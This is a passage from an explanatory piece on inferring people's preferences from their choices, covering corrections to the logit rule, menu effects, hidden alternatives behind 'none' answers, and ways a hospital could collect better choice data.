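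The researchers tested the formula with 77 people who chose routes around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw two extra routes on the right that were just as short. The logit rule predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and the corrected formula predicted 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differed significantly from the logit prediction but not from the corrected one. The group had only 37 people, so the true share could well be somewhat below the corrected prediction.

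The correction also changes how much a learner infers from a choice. With the logit rule, it learns too little from a path that has many similar alternatives and too much from an unusual one. The researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. The software couldn't consider every possible path, so it compared each demonstration with a random sample of paths. In the laptop task, the corrected formula gave more consistent estimates than the logit rule across samples of up to 100 paths, but the difference disappeared with larger samples. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, however, the logit rule gave the more consistent estimates when samples were small. These results don't show which estimates were more accurate, because nobody knew the people's true utilities.

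The designer must also decide what counts as similar. If a hospital measures similarity only by months gained and burden, it will treat getting a drug at home and getting it on the ward as duplicates, even though patients who care about being at home see them as very different options.

### Utilities that depend on the menu

Decoys and compromises need a broader correction, because there the other options change how attractive an option seems. *DeepHalo*, a neural network by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), lets an option's utility depend on the rest of the menu and splits it into parts. For treatment B on a menu with A and C, the utility is

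u(B) = base + effect of A + effect of C + joint effect of A and C.

A decoy effect appears as a positive effect of one other option, and a compromise effect appears as a positive joint effect of two extreme options. The designer can limit how many options can have a joint effect, which makes the results easier to interpret than those of most neural networks.

The network was first tested on invented market shares for soft drinks. People choose between a cola and a non-cola, and those who want a cola nearly always take Pepsi over Coke. Coke and 7-Up get 50% each when Pepsi isn't on the menu. Adding Pepsi cuts Coke's share to 1% and leaves 7-Up's at 50%. After training on 2,000 simulated picks from each of the 11 possible menus, the network correctly showed that Pepsi lowers Coke's utility relative to 7-Up's.

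DeepHalo also predicted real choices well. For journeys in London, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the options people picked was 53%, compared with 42% for the logit rule. But another flexible model with no menu effects reached 51%, so most of the improvement came from describing travellers and journeys better rather than from menu effects.

Such predictions don't establish what people value. Shares on a menu depend only on differences between utilities, so the data can't determine each option's utility separately. In the television experiment, adding the decoy raised B's utility relative to A's by 1. The decoy may have made B more attractive by 1, made A less attractive by 1, or had some combination of these effects. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that only such relative effects can be identified. The data also can't separate B's base utility from A's effect on it if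 B never appears without A.

Even a correctly estimated effect may be weak evidence of what people like. In the soft-drink data, Coke's utility falls when Pepsi is available because people who want a cola have a better one to choose, not because anyone has come to like Coke less.

Some of the estimated menu effects may come from differences between the people who saw each menu. In three of the data sets, the two San Francisco travel surveys and the Expedia hotel searches, people's traits or tastes influenced their menus. Tomlinson and colleagues derive a well-known model of menu effects without assuming that menus affect choices, by treating each person's menu as evidence of unrecorded traits. In its simplest form, DeepHalo reduces to the same model. A learner that only has to predict choices from menus assigned in the same way can use the model under either interpretation. But if the hospital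 plans to offer monitoring to everyone, it needs to know whether offering it changes patients' choices or whether it just tends to appear on the screens of patients who want different things.

### The alternatives behind "none"

When a survey includes an opt-out, researchers also can't see what options people have outside the survey. A patient who answers "none" to treatments A and B may plan to go without treatment, or she may know of something better elsewhere.

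Suppose A is worth 1 to patients, B is worth 0 and going untreated is worth −1. If those were the only possibilities, 9% of patients would answer "none" under the logit rule. If a neighbouring hospital also offers care at home, worth 2, the share answering "none" rises to 68%. A researcher who takes "none" to mean no treatment will infer that going untreated is worth about 2, more than either treatment, when it is the worst outcome.

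*Test of Choice Set Misspecification for Discrete Models of Consumer Choice*, by DeShazo, Cameron and Saenz, presents a statistical test for this error, in which a researcher lumps relevant substitutes together with everything else that people could spend their money on. Their later work, *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences*, adds the missing substitutes to the model. In the hospital's case, the probability of "none" would include a term for the neighbouring hospital's care as well as one for going untreated. The researcher has to know which substitutes exist, but not which one each person had in mind.

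In a comparison of models on survey data, ignoring the substitutes noticeably biased the estimates of how much people would benefit from what the survey offered. But the remedy depends on a complete list of substitutes, which the researcher again has to write. Asking everyone who answers "none" what they would do instead would help complete the list.

### What no reanalysis can repair

If two accounts of patients give every possible pick from a menu the same probability, more picks from that menu can't show which account is right, as with the weights for months and burden. A better method of analysis can favour one account only by adding an assumption or using other evidence. Several such pairs of accounts fit the hospital's log of choices between A and B, in which 73% picked A.

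| One account | Another that fits equally well | New evidence that could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone noticed B, and A is worth 1 more | 54% noticed B, and A and B are worth the same | Make B more prominent for some patients |
| A is worth 1 more | A is worth 0.5 more, and surgeons' recommendations add 0.5 | Compare patients who got no recommendation |
| Care at home is worth nothing | Care at home is worth 10 | Offer one treatment at home |
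| Patients are content with the ward | Patients have given up hoping for anything else | Provide home care for several years |
| No unlisted treatment appeals more | Most would prefer a treatment nobody listed | Ask before showing the list |

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) also concludes that analysts who can't observe option sets must either restrict their model of preferences and attention or collect richer data.

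### Collecting better picks

Randomly varying the menu can supply much of this evidence. It also prevents the error that tailored menus cause, so the learner doesn't need to correct for it by weighting. In the earlier example, three pairs of weights fitted the logged choices between A and B equally well but predicted that 56%, 44% or 15% of patients would pick B over monitoring. If 400 patients chose between B and monitoring, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, which is small enough to tell the three predictions apart.

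A hospital can't hide a suitable treatment from a random half of its patients just to improve its estimates, but it can offer a new service to some patients before others as it gradually introduces it, or vary the options shown in a survey that doesn't affect anyone's care.

The hospital can also vary the order of the list. Suppose 27% of patients pick B when it appears at the top of the screen, where everyone sees it, but only 8% do when they have to scroll down to find it. If position affects only whether patients notice B, about 30% of them noticed it at the bottom, because 8% is about 30% of 27%. This gives the hospital an estimate of how likely patients are to notice an option, which the peanut robot lacked. The calculation fails if patients take the first treatment on the list as a recommendation.

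When each question takes time, the learner should choose the most informative ones. Researchers have used this approach with robots for years, and Jeon and colleagues describe systems that select or construct pairs of movements for people to compare. A question is informative when the remaining descriptions of the person predict different answers to it. Suppose the hospital's tool gives a 50% probability to each of two pairs of weights for months and burden, (0.5, 0) and (4.5, 2). Both predict a 73% chance that the patient picks A over B, so asking her to choose between A and B would not change these probabilities. The first pair predicts a 56% chance that she picks B over monitoring, and the second predicts a 15% chance. If she picks B, the probability of the first pair rises to 79%, and if she picks monitoring, it falls to 34%.

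The tool can only search for questions that distinguish between the descriptions a programmer gave it. If none of them mentions care at home, it will never have a basis for choosing a question about it, however good its selection method is.

### Letting people add options

Patients can name what the programmer left out if the form lets them. The simplest addition is a "none of these" option, but a patient who chooses it shows only that something is missing or unwelcome. A blank line where she can write what she would want instead can show what it is.

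As in trials of decision aids, this question should come before the list, because the list may suggest what counts as a sensible answer. Staff can then group similar answers and add the common ones to a later menu. Once "care at home" is an option with a stated wait and treatment burden, the learner can estimate its utility from patients' choices, as it does for other options. It can't do so from the first answers, because they don't show what patients would give up to be at home.

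People leave a lot out when they write down what they want, as Ellis and Huang's subjects did in their instructions to an AI agent. A system that accepts free text should therefore ask follow-up questions. Language models could help sort the answers, but staff would still have to look for themes the models missed, as with the focus-group transcripts.

Patients also can't use a blank line to request an option they have never heard of. The hospital could test for this by describing care at home to a random half of its patients before asking what they want. If many more patients in that half ask for it, the fact that the others didn't is poor evidence that they wouldn't have chosen it.
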